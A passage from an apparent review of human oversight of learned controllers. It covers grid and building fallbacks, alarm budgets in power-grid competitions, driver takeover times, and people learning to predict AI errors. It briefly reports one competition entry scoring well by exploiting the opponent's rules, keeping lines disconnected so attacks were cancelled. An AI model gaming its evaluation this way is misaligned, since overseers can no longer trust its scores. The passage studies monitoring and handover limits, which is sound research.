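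Early versions of the network had a low average error, the usual measure of accuracy, but their predictions did not distinguish good actions from bad ones. The ordinary rules had rarely varied their settings, so the network had learned to predict energy use from the state of the building alone. The researchers found this by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then made these comparisons the main test for releasing a new model.

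The controller also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F to obtain water at 45°F. This saved energy but created a limit that nobody had written down. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water 2°F too warm until the model learned the change. The team retrained the model every day, which shortens that period but also makes each day's controller slightly different from the one people watched the day before.

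Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the learned controller and the rules. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it broke the constraints about as often as the rules did. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every change of controller because the effects of the previous one could linger. This is reasonable for comparing energy use, but it leaves out the period that matters most for a handover, when the new operator or controller is still dealing with the previous one's decisions.

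### A heating network that underperformed

The heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied had a simpler fallback. The learned controller chose when to run two combined heat and power units and a boiler, and when to charge or discharge a heat store. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank went outside 45–85°C during production, the ordinary rules took over. Learned control resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range.

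| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

The learned controller did better than the rules on both measures over 90 simulated days, but worse on both over three days in the real network. The real test was short and its two runs began from different states, but the threefold difference in the shortfall is still large. The fallback was not designed to catch this problem. A controller can deliver water several degrees below the 70°C production target while the tank stays well inside its limits. This kind of safeguard prevents dangerous temperatures, but someone needs another way to detect poor service.

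The automatic return to learned control saves the operators work, but it also puts the same controller back in charge under the conditions that have just led to a violation. Trane's manual switch at least gave someone the chance to ask what had gone wrong.

### A controller that defers to an optimiser

These plants changed controllers mainly after a limit had been crossed or an action had failed. A more ambitious design hands over when the situation seems unlike those the controller was trained on. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies this design to the local power networks that deliver electricity to homes and businesses. The learned controller, a neural network, sets generators, batteries, capacitor banks and transformers. Its epistemic uncertainty is measured by the disagreement among several predictions of future cost. If that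 uncertainty passes a threshold, a conventional optimiser chooses the settings instead. The optimiser solves a simplified model of the power network for the current time step, with the network's limits built in. It takes longer than the neural network but does not depend on training data.

To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller did considerably worse than a reference policy, either in cost or in broken limits. The threshold is the score that a chosen share of these states fall below. If the share is 10%, the optimiser would have taken over in the other 90%. Like an alarm calibrated on past failures, the threshold is less reliable when new kinds of trouble appear.

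Zhang tested the design on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points. At the 10% setting, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess penalty for breaking limits in the critical states. At 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%.

The high handover rate accounts for much of this. If the optimiser removed the whole excess whenever it ran, handing it 75.8% of episodes at random would remove about 76% of the excess. On that assumption, choosing episodes by uncertainty cut the remainder from about 24% to 6%, a real gain but smaller than the headline figure. The study concentrated on unusual conditions, such as surges in demand, clouds over solar panels and falsified sensor readings, so ordinary service might need fewer handovers. If it did not, a controller that gave up control three-quarters of the time would be hard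 to justify except as a way to save computing time.

The uncertainty score did have one clear advantage over the four measures of novelty, which detected unusual conditions but did not distinguish the harmful ones. Both kinds of score separated unusual episodes from ordinary ones, with a ROC-AUC of 98.6% for the largest ensemble and 97.7% for the best novelty measure. Zhang also ranked episodes by how much less reward the learned controller earned than the reference. The uncertainty score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with this loss, where 1 would mean an identical order, while the novelty measures had correlations between −0.22 and −0.16.

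Zhang has reported these results only for simulated networks, and the design involves no human operator. Using it on a real network would again raise the problem of trustworthy measurements. In some of the tests, false sensor readings raise the learned controller's uncertainty, but an optimiser working from the same readings could still choose the wrong settings.

### Alarms with a price

Human operators staff high-voltage transmission grids around the clock, and a 2021 competition tested whether an automatic controller could call on them at the right time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) reports the design and results. The competition was part of a series started by RTE, the French transmission operator, and attracted 100 participants. Their controllers ran a simulated network of 36 substations for a week at a time, making a decision every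 five minutes. The controllers could reroute power by reconnecting equipment at a substation, or change how much the power stations produced.

A program called the opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. When a line is out, its power flows through other lines. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, which can overload the next one and start a cascade. A run failed when some customers lost power.

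The controller could send an alarm naming one of three regions of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave it an attention budget b, which stood for how much the operator was willing to listen:

b(t + 1) = b(t) − 1, if the controller sends an alarm at step t

b(t + 1) = min{3, b(t) + 1.5/288}, if it does not

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day and takes 16 hours to replace what one alarm uses. The controller could send an alarm only if enough of the budget remained. Even starting with a full budget, it could send at most 13 alarms in a week.

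An alarm counted as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. The organisers reasoned that an operator needs time to study the situation, but that a warning more than an hour ahead is too vague to act on. Few tests treat a late alarm as a miss, as this one did. The penalty for a failure with no valid alarm was 200 points. A valid alarm earned up to 100 points, less about a third if it named the wrong region, and a week without failure also earned 100. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the network made up the other 70%.

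The two best entries each kept the network running in 16 of 24 test weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. According to the published alarm times, six of the other seven failures had an alarm ten minutes before the collapse, too late to count, and the seventh had one 75 minutes before. Together, the two entries detected all 16 failures by the usual definition of detection, but only nine by the competition's definition.

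Most of the late alarms followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, after which the network collapsed within minutes. A score computed from the state of the grid could not have predicted a random disconnection, but a controller could have detected beforehand that the grid would not withstand one.

The valid alarms came 15 to 45 minutes ahead, but judging by their scores, only one of the nine named the right region. Random guessing among the three regions would be expected to get three right. Luck also helped with the timing. In two of the test weeks, Marot and colleagues found that the entries' last alarms fell close to the ideal moment partly because the attention budget then ran out. Both entries would probably have sent another alarm later if they could.

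The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day. If that rate held across all its runs, it sent about 80 alarms and gave useful warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been justified at the time, since the controller could have been in real danger and then recovered. Even so, an operator would have had to investigate about 16 alarms for every failure the winner usefully predicted.

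### Why a better controller is harder to monitor

In the top three entries, the alarm depended partly on what the controller could still do. The winning entry used a network to predict how its actions would affect the power lines, and it searched for sequences of up to four actions. It raised an alarm only when it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. The runner-up relied more on rules, but it also used a trained model to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the third-placed entry searched a tree of possible futures, which helped it identify critical situations early.

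Marot and colleagues also tried two alarm rules that didn't account for the controller's abilities. The first raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if this would cause a severe overload and there had been no recent alarm. They tested both rules on 24 month-long scenarios with two controllers, one that never acted and one that used extensive simulation to choose corrective actions. Both controllers eventually failed in every scenario.

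| Alarm rule | Valid alarms with the passive controller | Valid alarms with the capable controller |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also simulates further line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

An overload while a line is out will very probably make the grid fail if nobody acts, so the rule predicts the passive controller's failures well. The capable controller resolves many of the same overloads, but the rule still raises alarms for them. These alarms use up the attention budget and can leave none for the real emergency. The capable controller's remaining failures also have more complicated causes or follow an attack too quickly.

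Suppose, for example, that a grid has ten serious overloads in a week. With a passive controller, the first one brings the grid down, so a rule that raises an alarm at every serious overload is right. A capable controller might resolve nine and fail at the tenth. The same rule would then raise nine false alarms before the correct one, so only one alarm in ten would be right, and none would be if the alarm budget ran out before the tenth.

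The passive controller is still not preferable, since it fails at problems that the capable one solves. However, engineers cannot expect an alarm to be as accurate on a strong controller as it was on a weak one. An operator's own sense of danger may have the same weakness. People who learned to treat an overload as an emergency on a manually run grid would often be wrong to do so when a controller handles most overloads by itself.

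### The 2023 competition

In 2023, the organisers changed the task so that the controller had to raise an alert if it might not be able to handle the loss of a line within the next hour. It no longer had to predict when a random disconnection would occur, only what would follow if one did. An operator could use the alert to strengthen the grid while all the lines were still working. The scoring considered whether the controller survived an attack long enough to give human operators a reasonable time to respond.

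In *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), Artelys describes its own entry, which combined a neural network for rerouting power with a conventional optimiser for changing production. The simulated network was now much larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines. Artelys scored 61.13 for its alerts, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two entries in its table. These scores are points on the competition's scale, not percentages of failures predicted, so they cannot be compared with the 2021 figure of five in eight.

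The second entry in that table outscored Artelys on both running the network and using renewable energy, so Artelys' narrow overall lead of 64.96 to 64.11 comes from the alerts. Artelys reports that it finished first, but van der Sar and colleagues name an entry by the company La Javaness as the winner and put Artelys second. Whichever ranking is right, the scores show that entries of similar skill can differ considerably in how well they detect their own limits.

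### From simulated operators to control rooms

AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has continued this work. Its slides from February list an interface for operators, the grid simulator from the competitions, several kinds of learned controller and an alarm function (AI4REALNET, 2026). These are the parts a test with real operators would need.

The project's own 2026 competition, however, did not score alarms. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* that 80% of the score came from operating costs, including blackouts, and 20% from the use of renewable energy. Their entry used optimisation and short simulations, with no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of 208 final test weeks, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

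This result is partly due to a quirk of the competition. The opponent cancelled an attack on a region if one of the region's attackable lines was already disconnected, and the entry deliberately kept one disconnected in each region. When the researchers stopped it from opening those lines in 764 tests of their own, the number of attacks rose from 62 to 2,378. Completed weeks fell only from 706 to 679, so most of the entry's success came from other parts of the design.

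Krame Kadurha and colleagues also trained models to predict whether the grid would survive disconnections 40 to 200 steps (roughly 3 to 17 hours) ahead, intending to use the predictions to choose among actions. Within a given situation, the simpler models ranked the available actions with a ROC-AUC of only 57% to 61%, little better than guessing. Ranking actions is a different task from warning an operator, and other models might do better, but the result offers no evidence that the 2021 window can be extended from one hour to several.

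*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a related tool that a transmission operator has installed in its control room. It searches for ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours and presents several plans with their advantages and disadvantages. The control-room staff choose a plan, or none, and carry it out themselves. Because they keep control throughout, they do not face a sudden handover, although they could still come to rely on the tool's suggestions.

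Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that GridOptions still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability before it can take on a more active role. They suggest, for example, that it could alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before. Their paper describes no experiment with operators, and the 2021 competition had no human operator, only a budget and a scoring rule. The organisers chose the 35-minute ideal and noted that later competitions might adjust it. Artelys considers the interface between the controller and the operator probably the most important piece still to be developed. None of these studies tested whether an operator who receives a correct alarm half an hour ahead can find a solution that the controller has missed.

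## Experiments on how quickly people take over

Most of what engineers know about how people respond to a takeover request comes from driving simulators. Many experiments resemble one that Gold, Damböck and colleagues described in *Take over!* (2013). Thirty-two BMW employees each sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the car. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it issued a takeover request. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the drivers got this warning five seconds before the car would reach the crash, and the other half got it seven seconds before. A separate group drove the same road manually and got no warning.

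Response time ended at the driver's first deliberate action, which the researchers defined as turning the wheel at least 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal at least 10% of the way. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets for the response times. After exclusions, it covers 28 drivers of the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
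| First braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers who had two more seconds of warning started braking about one second later, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. Even with the longer warning, they swerved or braked about three times as hard as the manual drivers. Few looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

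### What makes people faster or slower

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and individual conditions averaged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what caused the differences, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

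| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The large effect of holding a device is consistent with other work by Zhang, which found that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the request.

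People take over more slowly when they get a longer warning. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that these drivers see less need to respond as fast as they can, so they check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took an average of 19.8 seconds to take over. A measured takeover time therefore depends partly on the warning that the researchers chose to give, and engineers cannot treat it as a fixed human quantity in the timing condition.

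More warning still helps, because drivers use only part of the extra time. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier experiments whose averages show this pattern.

| Warning given | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Some of the rise in takeover time is an artefact, because a six-second response can't be recorded if the car hits the obstacle after four seconds. Zhang and colleagues analysed only takeover time in their meta-analysis, and cited an earlier review of 11 studies for the point that longer warnings also improve how well people take over. Liang (2025), a recent review of research on warning times, slightly overstates the meta-analysis's findings by crediting it with showing that improvement.

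### The people an average leaves out

The standard deviation of the 520 averages was 1.45 seconds, which measures how much experiments differ from one another. The spread between individual drivers matters more for safety, and it grows with the average. The correlation between a condition's average and its standard deviation was 0.82.

Response times are also skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape. About 2% of drivers would then need longer than a seven-second warning to touch the controls. If the car needs two of those seconds to get round the obstacle, drivers have to act within five seconds, and about 9% would be too late.

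Eriksson and Stanton measured takeover times, including the slowest, in a simulator study with no imminent danger. Twenty-six people travelled at 70 mph and received requests to take over or hand back control every 30 to 45 seconds. The researchers asked them to comply only when they felt it was safe. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds when drivers were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Times ranged from just under 2 seconds to 25.7 seconds. The slowest response came from a driver with no other task, which suggests caution or a lack of hurry more than an inability to respond.

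These long times matter for planned handovers, such as the approach to a motorway exit, but they do not mean that the same people would need 25 seconds in an emergency. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly needlessly. Stanton adds that designers should allow for the whole range of response times instead of the average.

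Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages also exclude participants who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. They add that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, perhaps beyond the 99.999th percentile. That percentile marks the slowest one in 100,000 takeovers, and their analysis covered fewer than 5,000 people. They therefore decline to recommend any warning time as safe.

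### Touching the controls and being in control

A driver can press the brake within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how drivers perform after they first touch the controls. In their simulator, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project, reports that drivers in this study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably at 70 mph, by which time they would have travelled more than a kilometre. Unsteady steering is not in itself dangerous on an empty road, but until it settles, the driver is less prepared for anything else that happens.

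Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, found a similar delay in drivers' visual attention to the road. Thirty Volvo employees rode on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden driver controlling it from the back seat (the "Wizard of Oz" method). Each participant received four non-urgent takeover requests, and all switched off the automation within ten seconds. They did not look at the road ahead as much as in manual driving until 15 seconds after the request.

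Part of the delay came from displaying the request on the instrument panel, where drivers looked first in 72% of cases. About 5% switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead. Measuring only the time until the driver takes control would have counted these as fast, successful takeovers.

Researchers disagree about how closely the speed and quality of a takeover are related. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which the two seemed independent, and suggests that findings may differ because studies allow drivers different amounts of time. The paper's system uses ten seconds of data on the driver's eyes, heart rate and skin, and data from the car, to predict a takeover before the request is made. In a simulator study, it sorted takeover times into three classes with 93% accuracy and takeover quality with 83%. A car could use such predictions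 to warn a distracted driver earlier. However, overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the slowest drivers, who most need the earlier warning.

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well a driver will control the car in the first few seconds after a handover. Their model represents errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and the delay between deciding and acting. It updates its estimate of each of these human limits from the driver's first movements of the wheel and pedals. In a study with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than a version that did not adapt. The model is in effect a runtime monitor for the driver, and it would need a fallback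 that can correct a bad steering input within a second or two.

### When no request comes

All of these times are measured from an alarm. A silent failure triggers no alarm, so the driver first has to notice that the car is doing something wrong. Pipkorn analysed a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable driver-assistance system for 30 minutes. A vehicle ahead then changed lane, revealing either a garbage bag or an imitation car in the way, and the system did not respond.

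Some drivers hit the object even though they were looking at the road. All but one of the participants looked surprised, so they had probably seen it. Some who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, while others steered too late. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the system, and interviews after the drive suggested they had expected it to avoid the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer any earlier.

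In a later experiment, other drivers met the same kind of scene after 30 minutes of automated driving, but they received a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached the object. Nobody crashed. The request probably explains much of the difference, because drivers who received it didn't have to judge for themselves whether the car would cope. Drivers in the first experiment did, and they were responsible for safety throughout. The type of automation also differed, so the request may not explain all of the difference.

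Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested silent failures in a simulated city with 48 experienced drivers who were familiar with driver-assistance systems. Each driver faced six hazards that the car did not respond to, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds. The driver never took over in 32 (about 15%) of the 218 cases with a recorded outcome.

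After allowing for other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of a takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 40. The odds were about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. Three-quarters of the drivers had a windscreen display showing what the car had detected or planned, but the display by itself did not significantly change the takeover rate.

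The 15% probably underestimates how often such failures would end in a crash. The simulator paused as soon as the driver steered or braked, and this counted as a success whether or not the car could still have avoided the hazard. The average margin before the collision was 1.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in that time and needs 12 to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²), so a driver who acted half a second later than average would have hit a stationary obstacle if they had only braked. The participants had also practised on one silent failure and then met six in a single session, so they had much more reason to expect one than a commuter whose car has worked well for months.

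### How far simulator results carry over

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them less careful or slower to respond. They also know that something is likely to happen, because they are in an experiment. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice alone makes the second takeover about one second faster than the first. A short session also cannot reproduce the habits people form over a year of uneventful trips.

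These limits could make simulator drivers look better or worse than real ones. Pipkorn's test-track results suggest that some experiments have made automation look worse than it is. Seventeen people drove through a mock road-work zone three times, once manually and twice after automated driving, and managed about equally well each time. In the experiment with takeover requests 9 or 18 seconds ahead, drivers also performed much like others who had steered throughout with only their speed automated.

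The results may differ partly because Pipkorn's participants drove on a real road and felt the forces of a real car. The timing of the request may also matter. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the request and the hazard arrived together, so drivers had to put down the tablet and find the wheel while the manual drivers could act at once. Pipkorn's participants had at least five seconds to do this before the road works or the obstacle came into view, which makes the comparison with manual driving fairer.

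For a fallen load or a sudden crash, however, the car may be unable to request a takeover earlier. The simulator design is realistic in such cases, even if it isolates the effects of automation on people poorly. Pipkorn's reassuring results apply to a system that detects its limit well before the driver has to act. They also come from small groups of one carmaker's employees. If all 30 drivers on the public road responded within ten seconds, the true share of slower drivers could still be almost 10%.

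### Ten seconds in the rules

UN Regulation 157 normally allows drivers ten seconds to take over before an automatic stop. That is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, and an earlier review of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, judged it adequate. Ten seconds would still be too short for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, but the result would be a stop on the motorway rather than an immediate loss of control.

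Giving drivers ten seconds to take over helps less when they respond quickly. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds switches off the automation, but their attention to the road may take another 13 seconds to recover. Pipkorn suggests that a camera watching the driver could keep the automation on until the driver has looked ahead. The draft of the newer UN framework has no numerical requirements, so it would presumably be up to manufacturers to show that their warnings suit the drivers who receive them.

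Control rooms would need their own measurements. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes came from operators' habits, and the organisers of the power-grid competition chose their 35-minute ideal by judgement, so neither is a measured takeover time. An equivalent experiment would sound an alarm for trained operators at different times before a simulated failure, and record both when they understood the problem and when they first touched a control.

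## Whether people can anticipate a controller's failures

A person supervising a learned controller could gain time by anticipating its failures instead of waiting for an alarm. After months of watching it, they may know which junctions it handles badly, and a display can show how uncertain it is from moment to moment. Experiments provide some evidence that both help, though mostly under easier conditions than those in a real network.

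### Learning when an AI makes mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn to predict an AI's mistakes. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that supplied the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying.

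In the simplest conditions, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a description such as "small circle" and right about all the others. Workers' choices improved with practice. One worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then separately on small blue ones, and only after another loss worked out that colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when the errors followed two descriptions instead of one, and they generally also earned less when the objects had more visible features.

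The researchers then made the errors less regular. Workers continued to improve when Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description and right about all the rest. When it was wrong about 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, workers barely improved, and only about half made the best choice.

The payoffs may explain part of this. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its answer pays on average when

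4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8

In the hardest condition, Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the description. Accepting was still the better choice, but it earned an average of one cent instead of four, so workers had much less to gain from finding the rule. Each unexpected loss of 16 cents also gave them reason to think there was no rule.

A camera-based controller may be closer to this last case. Bansal and colleagues note that errors can seem random to a person who does not see the features the AI relies on. The simulated aircraft steered by a side marking only from certain positions and in certain light, so a supervisor would have had few chances to learn the pattern. The workers in the game also received feedback after every choice, but drivers who take over early do not.

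*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few later studies directly compare patterns of AI errors. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a large online study, found that players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results, but skilled players may be better both at winning and at judging their partner.

*From Use to Oversight* reports a contrary result. Its 48 participants wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. One group had received a description meant to give them a "structural" mental model, an understanding of how the system works. This group understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Knowing how a system works may encourage people to trust it without helping them recognize when it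 errs or what to check.

People can also infer too much from a failure. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its mistakes. A driver who does this will take over in many places where the controller is reliable.

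Developers could spare users some of this trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. But developers must first find those groups through testing.

### When an update moves the errors

Even an accurate idea of a controller's habits can go out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which a more accurate version of an AI could make the human-AI team perform worse, if it made new errors where users had learned to trust the old version. They measure the risk by an update's compatibility:

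compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose a controller fails in 10 of 100 situations, all of them at roundabouts, and its driver has learned to take over at every roundabout. An update then removes those failures but adds five at motorway exits. This halves the controller's failure rate, but the driver still takes over at roundabouts unnecessarily and does not expect the failures at exits. Together, the driver and controller failed in none of the 100 situations before the update and may now fail in five. The updated controller still handles 85 of the 90 situations that the old one handled, so its compatibility is 94%. An update can therefore be dangerous despite a high compatibility score.

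Engineers can train a new version with an added penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, but Bansal and colleagues think that can be worthwhile if people can then predict the errors better. Frequent updates, such as the cooling plants' daily retraining, make errors harder to predict.

### What Tesla drivers watch for

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 Tesla users about two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot was mainly for highways, while FSD Beta, a test version of Full Self-Driving, also handled other roads. Both required constant supervision. Some drivers treated each update as a reason to start learning again. One tried every new release on the same stretches of road and, if it behaved badly on a stretch a few times, avoided using it there until the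 next update.

Other drivers relied on their knowledge of particular places. One always switched Autopilot off before a freeway corner where the map was wrong and switched it back on afterwards. Another expected the car to turn towards a woman waiting at a crossing and reported that it did so when the light turned green. Drivers also took over where lane markings disappeared, in tight bends, in bad weather, near pedestrians and in heavy traffic. Several were reluctant to use the system on unfamiliar roads because they had not seen how it behaved there.

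These rules resemble the simple descriptions in the assembly-line game, but they did not cover every failure. One driver's car turned sharply towards a tree beside a straight driveway. Another car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather, apparently for no reason.

Drivers also intervened when the car did something they would not have done, such as braking late or creeping forward while waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. This cue is ambiguous because, until little time is left to act, a car that will stop late looks the same as one that will not stop. One driver braked 80% of the time when cars ahead slowed quickly, despite being "pretty sure it would stop".

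Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. A simulator can show whether an intervention was needed. In a thesis on human error recognition, Spiessl adapted a standard lane-change test to automated driving so that it records false interventions as well as missed errors and response times.

An unnecessary intervention can still be a sensible one. If a crash costs L and a needless takeover costs g, the driver should leave the car in control only when the probability that it will cope is

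p > L / (L + g)

In Bansal and colleagues' game, L was 16 cents and g was the 4 cents that the worker gave up, so the threshold was 80%. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, the threshold is 99.9%. A driver who is 99% sure that the car will stop is then right to brake, even though 99 in 100 such interventions will be unnecessary. But a driver who always intervenes can keep a mistaken belief about the car's limits indefinitely.

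The interviews cannot show how often drivers anticipated failures correctly. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through online forums and Tesla communities; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Such enthusiasts probably understand the car's behavior better than most owners do. They also described software that Tesla has since replaced.

### Showing drivers the system's uncertainty

A display could help drivers who have not learned a controller's habits, or whose knowledge is out of date after an update. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol that told drivers of a simulated automated car when the automation was uncertain. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, describe the symbol as a confused face with outstretched palms. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer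 time to collision (the time until impact if nothing changed) than drivers without it. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet rated their trust in the system higher.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers seven bars, like a phone's signal indicator, in a simulator with changing weather. According to a summary in *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road but took over faster than the control group.

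Kunze and colleagues then tested a stylised heartbeat with 34 drivers. The car drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. The displayed heart rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear conditions to 140 in thick fog. At the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and all drivers received a takeover request seven seconds before they would have hit it.

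| Average result | With heartbeat display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The third was not, although Krüger and colleagues list the study among those that found faster takeovers. Drivers with the display did not clearly react sooner, but they handled the situation better after taking over. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation midway.

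As the fog thickened, drivers with the display trusted the system less. The share of time they spent on the tablet fell by 22 percentage points from the last clear stretch to the foggy stretch before the request. Drivers without the display could also see the fog, but their trust in the system and their work on the tablet did not change with it.

However, drivers with the display reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear conditions. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display, and some disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues doubted that drivers would keep doing so over longer periods if the car drove safely.

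Signals that drivers can notice without looking directly at them may require less effort. Krüger and colleagues report that a later display by Kunze's team, which combined peripheral vision with vibration, led to a lower workload and better takeovers than one that needed direct attention. Krüger's team tested a belt with 16 small motors that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, and more strongly as a collision came closer. When the sensors could not tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions. Fourteen drivers tried the belt in a simulator and could understand the signal and use it when they needed it. However, they were driving manually with assistance, so the experiment did not test a handover.

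### Displays for silent failures

An uncertainty display doesn't help when the controller is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of silent failures therefore tested displays that let drivers compare the car's view of the road with their own. One group saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around every object the car had detected, a second saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the path ran into the hazard, or both.

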